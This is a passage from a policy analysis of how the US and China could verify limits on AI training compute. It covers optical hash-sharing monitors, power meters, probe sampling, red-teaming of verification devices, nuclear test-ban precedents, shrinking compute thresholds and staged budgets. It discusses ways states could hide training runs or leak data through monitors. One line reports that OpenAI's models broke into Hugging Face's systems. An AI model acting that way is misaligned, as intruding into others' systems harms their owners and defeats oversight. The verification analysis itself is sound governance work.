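Now suppose analysts get better AI, which combines the yes-or-no answers with satellite pictures, hiring records and data on chip purchases. The chance of catching a run under the third arrangement rises to 90 percent, but the exposure rises to $25 billion. Neither government would sign, even though monitoring has improved. They might still reach an agreement by allowing fewer questions, if that brought the exposure back below $20 billion and kept the chance of detection above 80 percent.

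The 80 percent figure is a political choice, and opponents of an agreement can keep raising it. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which she found that technical evidence limits the plausible range but politicians decide how much remaining risk to accept. Opponents of a test ban, for example, could always assume the best possible conditions for hiding an explosion in a cavity. Daley expects similar arguments over compute limits, including some "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements."

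Coe and Vaynman's argument is less discouraging for computing than for missiles, because cryptography can provide some assurance without giving inspectors full access. An inspector who enters a missile factory can't avoid seeing the machinery, but a program can add up the entries in a log and release only one word. Daley calls the goal "filterability," meaning that the inspected state can check for itself what a monitor collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley regards filterability against a hostile state as conjecture, which is a good reason to fund the research before relying on filterability.

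States also spy on each other already, so monitoring gives away only what a rival doesn't already know. Satellites can find a large data center, and a rival would probably learn less from an official count of the chips inside than from a log of the work they do. This is another reason to start with counts of chips and sites.

A rule that only required both states to declare their largest training runs in advance would also need less assurance. If one state failed to detect an undeclared run by the other, it would lose some warning, but it wouldn't have held back its own work. Daley thinks such a rule could appeal to both sides only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent.

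### Devices that neither side has to take on faith

Baker and colleagues recommend open designs, which let both countries look for flaws but don't prove that a finished device matches its design. Researchers have shown that a chip factory can plant a back door by changing the chemical treatment of some transistors, without changing the visible layout. The safest parts to share are therefore those too simple to hide anything in.

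The draft design *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* takes this idea a long way. Each country uses only its own electronics, and a beam of light is all that passes between them. The check on a data center's outgoing traffic works roughly like this:

1. An optical splitter, which contains no electronics, divides the light in the outgoing cable into two copies.
2. One copy goes to a computer that the verifier built, and the other to a computer that the prover built. Both are inside the data center.
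3. The verifier's computer calculates a hash of the traffic and signs it.
4. It sends the signed hash, again as light, to the prover's computer, which calculates the same hash from its own copy.
5. If the two hashes match, the prover forwards the signed one to the verifier's home country.

The verifier's computer monitors all data leaving the building but can't send that data to the verifier, because its only outgoing connection runs through the prover. The prover can't change the hash without invalidating the signature. The signature scheme must allow only one valid signature per message. Otherwise, the verifier's computer could leak data a few bits at a time by choosing among valid signatures.

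Two countries could do something similar with power meters. Each would build its own meter to a shared specification and clamp it to the same cable, and the two readings should agree within a stated margin. If they didn't, the countries would know that one meter was wrong but not which one, so they would also need an agreed way to test both.

Random selection helps inspectors catch tampering when a cheater would have to alter many devices. Suppose China built ten million current probes for its own chips, and American inspectors could choose which ones to take apart. To hide a run of 10^26 operations, China would have to alter about 32,000 probes, or 0.32 percent. By opening about 940 probes chosen at random, the inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered probe, provided they could recognize the alteration.

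Sampling works differently for gateways, because a site may have only one. The maker could deliver ten, and the other country could pick one at random to install and take the other nine apart. If the maker had altered one gateway, the change would go undetected only if the other country picked that gateway to install, a 10 percent chance. If the maker had altered two or more, at least one would be among the nine taken apart. By Cankaya's cautious estimate, the parts for ten gateways would cost about 0.1 percent as much as a large data center.

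The two countries also need people to attack the devices, because taking devices apart doesn't reveal a design weakness that both countries have overlooked. The attackers should preferably come from both countries and work on the same devices. Daley suggests that such tests should use threat models agreed in advance, disclose who paid, and report how uncertain the results are. Other researchers should repeat the tests. For sensitive attacks, a panel with security clearances could keep the methods secret and publish the conclusions. The panel matters because a team that finds a flaw might prefer to keep it for its own country's spies. Tying each team's pay and reputation to the flaws it discloses would help a little, but neither government could be sure that the other's team had disclosed everything.

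If the devices attach to chips that the United States won't sell to China, Chinese attackers can't practice on them at home. The two teams could work in a third country, or start with an older chip that both can buy.

### Moving the hard part into one building

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which simple devices commit the prover to its records and one jointly overseen data center checks those records, as in the example of the operator with 48,000 chips.

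This division makes trust easier to build. A device that only has to make a record that can't be changed later can be simple enough for engineers to understand completely. The computers that read code and model weights can't be that simple, but they can be kept in a single building that both countries watch being built, guard together and check everything that goes into. That building also becomes the best target for spies in either country. If one side destroyed it or walked out, checks would stop everywhere, so the agreement would need a second site or a rule for what happens until checks resume.

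Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that verification will be hard. They suppose that developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve rapidly. They also suppose that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that. On these assumptions, they judge several kinds of agreement:

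| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "yes" for data centers is encouraging, but the five years begin only when a serious effort does. That answer is also a judgment rather than a test result, and some of the people who reached it, including Onni Aarne and Aaron Scher, also worked on other estimates of lead times. None of the institutions listed on the paper is Chinese. A Chinese official might agree with the paper and still want Chinese engineers to reach the same conclusion independently.

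### Practicing together for twenty years

Seismologists from opposing blocs faced a similar problem during the Cold War. In 1959, American and Soviet scientists drew opposite conclusions from the same limited data. In 1976, the Group of Scientific Experts began meeting in Geneva under the body now called the Conference on Disarmament.

The group ran three global tests of exchanging and processing seismic data, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995 to 2000, according to Ringdal and colleagues. The first came eight years after the group began and 12 years before the treaty. Experts learned which data to send, how to combine it and what went wrong, without having to settle whether any country should stop testing nuclear weapons.

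Norway's work on seismic monitoring shows how a design can spread without states buying a rival's equipment. In 1985 the Norwegian institute NORSAR opened NORESS, a small group of seismometers that it had developed with American scientists to study seismic events up to 3,000 kilometers away. It then invited the whole Conference on Disarmament to a workshop, and 84 people from 41 countries came to hear briefings and see its facilities. NORESS became the model for stations that other countries built for themselves.

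When governments negotiated the comprehensive test ban from 1994 to 1996, they drew heavily on the group's results. This account comes from Ringdal, who was the group's scientific secretary for all of its 20 years and has reason to be proud of its work. Still, the negotiators had a system that experts from many countries had already tried out, whereas their predecessors in 1958 had to invent one during the talks. The group couldn't supply the political will, which came only after the Cold War.

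Daley warns that two decades would be too long for AI, and that the seismologists had existing arms control institutions to work in. An AI group would need to test and revise in short cycles, perhaps beginning with parallel national or unofficial exercises. For example, laboratories in both countries could train the same public model on their own chips and exchange the power readings. Each would estimate how many operations the other had used and compare the estimate with the true figure. The exchange would reveal something about each country's chips but nothing about its best AI, because the model would be public.

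### Measuring each other's explosions

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 went further by having the United States and the Soviet Union measure nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), an essay by Panda and James McKeon, includes a photograph of both countries' flags on a tower at the Nevada Test Site during the first of the two experiments.

The visits bore on the dispute over the 1974 limit of 150 kilotons, in which the formula for Nevada made Soviet explosions look about three times too large. The formulas that relate an explosion's magnitude M to its yield Y have the form

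M = a + b log Y

where a depends partly on the rock at the site. If they know b, a single explosion whose yield they have measured in some other way gives them a, and they can then estimate the yields of other explosions in similar rock from far away. A few days of access can therefore make years of distant monitoring more accurate.

The United States ratified the limit two years after the experiment, which suggests that the visits helped. But relations between the two countries were improving anyway, and a government that allows foreign scientists onto its nuclear test site has already decided that it wants some kind of agreement. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and they expect the same for AI.

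An AI version could use a training run of known size. Each country could set aside 1,000 chips about as fast as an H100, which would perform about 3.5 × 10^22 operations in a day at 40 percent of peak speed. Visitors from the other country would install their own meters and taps. The hosts would train a public model on some days and disguise the training as other work on the rest. The visitors would learn how well their instruments work on the other country's chips, and the hosts would learn what information the instruments reveal. The two countries would have to repeat the exercise for new chips, because chip designs change much faster than the geology of a test site.

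### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

Contact between the US and Chinese governments on AI grew quickly in the autumn of 2026, but it hasn't reached verification. On September 20, during trade talks in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The proposal left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry said the talks included a first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

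Trump and Xi endorsed further talks in Washington days later. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. China spoke more generally of exchanging views and preventing misuse. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the dialogue and the incident channel agreed at the same summit as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings.

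The two countries also disagree about where rules should come from. In late September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On November 19, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). When the two leaders met that day, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports new friction over American restrictions on AI chips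 and says another meeting is expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The promised dialogue was slow to take shape. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still hadn't explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. On November 24, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the talks should cover next, still gave November as the date of the next round.

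The best guide to what that round might cover is a Chinese commentary, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which cites people involved on the Chinese side of the negotiations. It lists shared grades of AI risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework that includes more countries. Verification isn't on the list, but the commentary calls for reporting rules that cover which incidents count, how soon a country must report them, and what happens if it doesn't. A country can't respond to an unreported incident unless it can find out about it, so a serious discussion of what happens when a country fails to report would lead the negotiators toward verification.

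### What one country can build alone

A government doesn't need a rival's permission to begin, and some of the work keeps most of its value if the rival never joins.

| Component | What a country can do alone | What needs the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Build prototypes and attack them | Attacks by the rival's own experts |
| Registry | Record the chips and sites at home | Shared definitions, and access to check the entries |
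| Staff | Hire, train and hold mock inspections | Agreed procedures and joint exercises |
| Meters, taps and gateways | Test them in domestic data centers | The final specification, random selection and installation |
| Chip features | Add them to chips made at home | Agreement on what the signed records mean, and a way to check that the chips are genuine |
| Neutral data center | Build a trial version | The site, the guards, the computers and the software |

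A country can safely start the work in the first three rows at home. Research would reveal weaknesses in any design, a registry would help catch smugglers, and trained inspectors could check domestic rules. If the rival joined later, the two countries would have to reconcile their definitions and manuals, which would be tedious but wouldn't require them to replace any hardware.

A device finished without the rival's engineers is a worse bet, because the rival will likely refuse it. In the test for starting early, a 50 percent chance that the tool would prove useless gave an expected benefit of $6 billion. If the likely refusal raised that chance to 90 percent, the benefit would fall to $1.2 billion, barely more than the $1 billion cost before counting any misuse. Bringing the rival's engineers in while the specification is still a draft could be worth more than several months of faster work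 at home. Even activation keys shared between the two governments are of little use if one of them doesn't trust the chip that checks the signatures.

Of these tools, the neutral data center loses the most value if one country builds it alone. Both sides need to trust it, and a rival that joined after it was built would have good reason to ask for a new one. A trial version at home can still teach engineers how to run the checks, as long as nobody expects the rival to use it. The contacts that could settle where to build the neutral center might begin with something much smaller, such as the "expert verification exchange" that Panda and McKeon propose.

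## What early building can waste, and how to stage it

Money spent on verification tools can be wasted even if a rival agrees to limits. Most of the tools count chips or operations, and these counts become less informative each year because developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less compute. A government can also write the wrong number into a law or put the wrong circuit into a chip. It can limit these losses by choosing carefully what to build first and how much to commit at each step.

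### When fewer operations are enough

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally guessed too high (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects AI to speed up the search for more of them.

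*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. The table compares this with a slower, threefold gain.

| Years from now | Operations at a sixfold gain | H100s needed for 90 days | Operations at a threefold gain | H100s needed for 90 days |
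|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |

New chip features take at least 3.7 years to reach most of the chips that matter. By then, at a sixfold gain, about 40 H100s would be enough, too few for any inspectorate to find.

A limit on a fixed level of capability therefore has a useful life. If the capability takes C operations today, the verifier can't detect runs smaller than U, and efficiency grows g-fold a year, the limit holds for about

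log(C ÷ U) ÷ log g years

Suppose the verifier misses anything smaller than 1,000 H100s running for 90 days. A limit set at today's 10^26 FLOP would last 1.9 years if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, and 3.2 years if it improves threefold. Detecting runs a tenth as large would add only about 15 months at the faster rate.

Training spread over many sites shortens this further. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centers. As one remedy, they favor restricting the connections between chips. For example, each group of 128 chips would keep its fast internal links but have only a slow connection to the outside, enough to send out text but not to train jointly with other groups. Inspectors could check this without reading any code. But at a sixfold gain, 128 H100s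 could do today's 10^26 run alone in about three years.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that somebody was monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic said "most" models, so its strongest ones may have used more. Nesov guesses that one of them took 3 × 10^26 operations and that the newest methods would cut this to about 10^26, which is still a large run. These are an outsider's guesses, but the point about "most" is right.

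The sixfold figure may also exaggerate what a small cluster can do, because gains measured at the frontier may not carry over fully to 150 chips. Some algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which a technique might make a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 four times as efficient.

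Training is also only part of what makes AI powerful. A company that trains a model on 900 chips still needs far more chips to serve millions of customers, or to run thousands of copies as researchers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a rule under which each company would log all its compute by purpose and publish the shares. In their example, research on new capabilities takes 66 percent of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. The rule needs no training threshold, but someone has to know how many chips the company has, which a registry records. Compute allocation is already one of three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

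Dean and Larsen concede that simple logs wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company with a million H100-equivalents could misreport 60,000 of them, enough for almost two runs of 10^26 operations at once. That error is tolerable in a rule about shares but not in a ban on secret training. The registry is probably the tool least vulnerable to falling compute needs, and the on-chip operation counter is among the most vulnerable.

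### Numbers written into law

California has already been through two thresholds. DeepSeek's cheap training run soon made SB 1047's cost test look outdated, but the vetoed bill had a way to adjust. The California Legislature's text would have required a state agency to update the definition of which models it covered every year from 2027.

Its successor, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the National Law Review. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists concessions to the bill's opponents, including the removal of the Attorney General's power to adjust a key definition by regulation. Changing the 10^26 threshold will take another act of the legislature. The state's technology department must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions, starting on January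 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The threshold had been in force for less than seven months when it failed in an important case. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and McCandlish says the incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June it has recommended 10^25, although it expects the lower number to affect its own models more than those of most competitors.

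The EU already sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising it to 10^26, the number California uses, and reviewing it regularly. Another group wants California to lower its threshold to 10^25. There are reasons for both, because the largest training runs keep growing while capable models need fewer operations. No single number can follow both trends. The EU's law lets the Commission revise the threshold but contains no formula for doing so.

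Legal mistakes can at least be fixed. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By November the state had recommended mandatory standards, outside oversight, emergency shutdown powers and authority to cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). That is quick for a legislature, though it took a serious incident to start the process. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's early choices to shape how it manages AI risks for years.

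### Flaws that nobody can recall

Hardware is harder to repair. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. The act resembles chip verification more closely than they mention, because it required makers of digital audio recorders to build in a system that blocked copies of copies. Manufacturers complied, but people copied music on computers, which the requirement didn't cover.

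Suppose a government makes a feature compulsory and someone finds a flaw in its circuit a year later. By then, at 2026 rates, makers would have sold about 30 million H100-equivalents with the flaw, and replacing them at $17,000 each would cost $510 billion. No government would pay that, so the flaw would stay. If someone found the same flaw in 300 test chips at $43,000 each, the waste would be about $13 million.

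A law can avoid some of this waste by stating what a feature must prove and leaving the method open. Tavenner reports that CSET advises the Commerce Department to accept, at first, any location check that meets its four criteria. Semiconductor Engineering finds that no single approach works best for every chip. Under a treaty, however, leaving the method open would mean that a rival had to vet every maker's method. A sensible compromise would be to standardize the signed record a chip outputs, but not the circuit that produces it.

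### Sales lost to chips nobody tracks

The direct cost of tracking chips can be small. IAPS estimates that a software location check would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Chip makers have more reason to fear losing customers to a competitor that doesn't track its chips. Joseph Hoefer argued in Tech Policy Press in 2025 that mandatory tracking could do more harm than good, partly because the US government was then negotiating AI deals with individual countries.

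Suppose buyers outside the United States and China spend $100 billion a year on American AI chips, and 3 percent of that spending moves to untracked Chinese chips. American firms would lose $3 billion a year. The verifier would also no longer be able to track about 180,000 H100-equivalents a year, enough for five training runs of 10^26 operations each.

Nobody has a good estimate of that 3 percent. In China, the question may hardly matter, because American export policy doesn't appear to be changing the country's push to make its own AI chips, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Verification could even increase sales. Baker and colleagues suggest that if sellers could show how customers use exported chips, the United States might not need to ban sales to whole countries. That would require much more than a location check,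 so for the next few years a loss of sales is more plausible than a gain.

### Choosing the rule that fits the tool

Governments may also favor a rule because they already have a working tool to verify compliance with it. The 1963 nuclear test ban, for example, left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes.

AI researchers already make similar substitutions, and some acknowledge it. Scher and Thiergart think an ideal agreement might require proof that a system is safe, but they analyze compute thresholds instead because too little is known about proving safety. That is reasonable in a research paper, but a compute threshold would be a worse basis for a treaty if officials chose it mainly because they had already stockpiled devices for counting operations.

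Developers would also adapt to a limit. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index, because the company had improved the training that follows pretraining. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies to do more of this later training, which might make the models less safe. If that happened, a tool that measured only pretraining would help enforce a rule that made models more dangerous.

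One way to limit waste is to check, before paying for a tool, whether it would help verify compliance with several possible rules. Plausible rules include a duty to declare large training runs, a cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research, compulsory tests for models above a stated capability, and a limit on the number of AI chips in each country.

### What to start first

A planner can rank components by lead time, cost, how many of these rules each would serve, and how easily a later government could undo it.

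| Component | Lead time | Rough cost | Rules served, out of four | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | 1–4 years for results | $20 million a year | 4 | Stop paying |
| Red-team contests | 6–12 months | $5 million a year | 4 | Stop paying |
| Inspectors' course and its staff | 1 year | $10 million a year | 4 | Return staff to other jobs |
| Open specifications | 1–2 years | $3 million a year | 3 | Easy until makers adopt them |
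| Pilots in working data centers | About 1 year | $12 million a year | 3 | Remove the equipment |
| Registry of sites and large clusters | 6 months for sites; 1–2 years for chips | $10 million a year | 3 | Delete it, though copies may survive |
| Retrofit devices | 1–3 years to develop, then months to install | $220 million for gateways; far more for a probe on every chip | 2 | Unplug them |
| Mandatory chip features | 3.7–7.9 years | $5 billion a year if they add 1 percent to chip prices | 2 | Almost impossible once sold |

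The gateway price comes from Cankaya, and the chip lead time from Petrie and Aarne. The other costs and the scores are rough judgments that a planner should replace.

The components in the first six rows are cheap, useful under most rules and fairly easy to abandon, so a government can start them together. For the last two, it should pay for design and testing now and leave large purchases or mandates for later. It can also build a registry in stages. CNAS (2025) points out that the Commerce Department could use its existing powers to require notice whenever someone exports a controlled chip or transfers its ownership.

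Before spending anything, officials should write down the conditions for continuing or stopping each program, because the people who run it will later have jobs and contracts to protect.

| Component | Evidence needed before the next stage | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | A prototype works on a real training run, not only in simulation | No design looks promising after three years |
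| Red-team contests | Attackers who have the full design fail, or leave damage an inspector can see | The same weakness survives two redesigns |
| Inspectors' course | Trainees catch most of the violations that hosts stage for them | No data center has granted real access after six months |
| Open specifications | Two makers build devices separately and get matching readings | No maker will build one within two years |
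| Pilots | Devices on at least 1,000 chips detect nine in ten disguised runs, with few false alarms | Success depends on access that no company would grant |
| Registry | Owners' totals match makers' sales records to within 1 percent | Officials use it for unrelated purposes, or dangerous runs need too few chips to count |
| Retrofit devices | Both countries' experts have attacked them, and an agreement is close | They can't rule out hidden work as large as the rule forbids |
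| Mandatory chip features | Outsiders have attacked test chips for a year, and the feature serves at least two likely rules | Testers find a flaw that firmware can't fix |

The figures in the table, such as nine in ten, are starting points for debate. Planners should make any changes to them before the results arrive.

### An illustrative budget

Consider three policies for 2027 through 2031. All the numbers are invented or very rough, and they leave out misuse and lost sales.

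Under the staged policy, a government spends $60 million a year on the first six components for two years, a total of $120 million. The results have an even chance of justifying a second stage, which would cost $600 million: $180 million to continue the first six components for three years, $220 million for gateways to keep in storage, and $200 million for test chips and a trial neutral data center. The expected cost of the policy is $420 million.

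Under a full mandate, the government requires the features in every new chip at once. Modified chips ship from 2028, so buyers pay an extra $5 billion a year for four years. Under the third policy, the government waits.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that governments want a limit in this period, and that having tools that work and fit the rule is then worth $100 billion. Installation and inspections would then cost the government $5 billion whichever policy it had followed, so their expected cost is $1 billion.

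| | Staged | Full mandate now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost before any agreement | $0.42 billion | $20 billion | $0 |
| Expected cost of installation and inspections | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Chance that the tools are ready and fit the rule | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Expected benefit | $8 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected net result | $6.6 billion gain | $11 billion loss | $1 billion gain |

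The staged policy is better than waiting even if it raises the chance of having usable tools only from 10 percent to just over 12 percent. If the first stage fails, the government loses $120 million, which is less than the mandate would cost buyers in nine days. Waiting would be better if the expected harm from misuse under the staged policy reached about $5.6 billion.

The mandate does worst here because its extra 10 percentage points are worth only $2 billion. It would do better than the staged policy if working tools were worth more than about $1 trillion.

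### Too slow, or already too much

People who fear for human survival would put the value far above $1 trillion, so on these numbers they should prefer the mandate. They can also object that three six-month reviews would delay chip features by a year and a half, while tens of millions of chips went into service without those features.

Their case depends on the mandate being more likely to produce tools that fit. If a hurried design counted the wrong thing, the extra 10 points would disappear, and placing a higher value on survival would not restore them. Part of the delay is also avoidable, because engineers can begin designing the next version while others attack the current one, so that reviews hold up only irreversible steps.

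A mandate also wouldn't help much if danger were only a year away, because the chips wouldn't arrive in time. Scher and Thiergart think that, with enough political will, states could probably verify many agreements at very short notice by using physical access in place of technology that isn't ready. When there is very little warning, more inspectors and a better registry would therefore be more useful than a rush to change the chips.

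Critics on the other side would not start the first stage. Winter and Bullock describe the libertarian view of writers such as Adam Thierer, who want government to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards, and otherwise leave AI developers alone. From that position, even a small program looks harmful because it creates officials and contractors who gain from a limit, and because it may make a bad treaty easier to sign. A government could also use a registry to find the buildings that house computing capacity if it later decided to tax or seize that capacity.

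Winter and Bullock answer that an unprepared government may still regulate after a frightening incident, and do it clumsily. This is a good argument for building expertise and testing, but a weaker one for the registry, which would make clumsy intervention easier as well as careful intervention. A government worried about this could leave out the registry and the inspectors and still fund grants, contests and specifications for $28 million a year. Critics who expect any limit on AI to do harm would oppose that too, and better safeguards won't persuade them.
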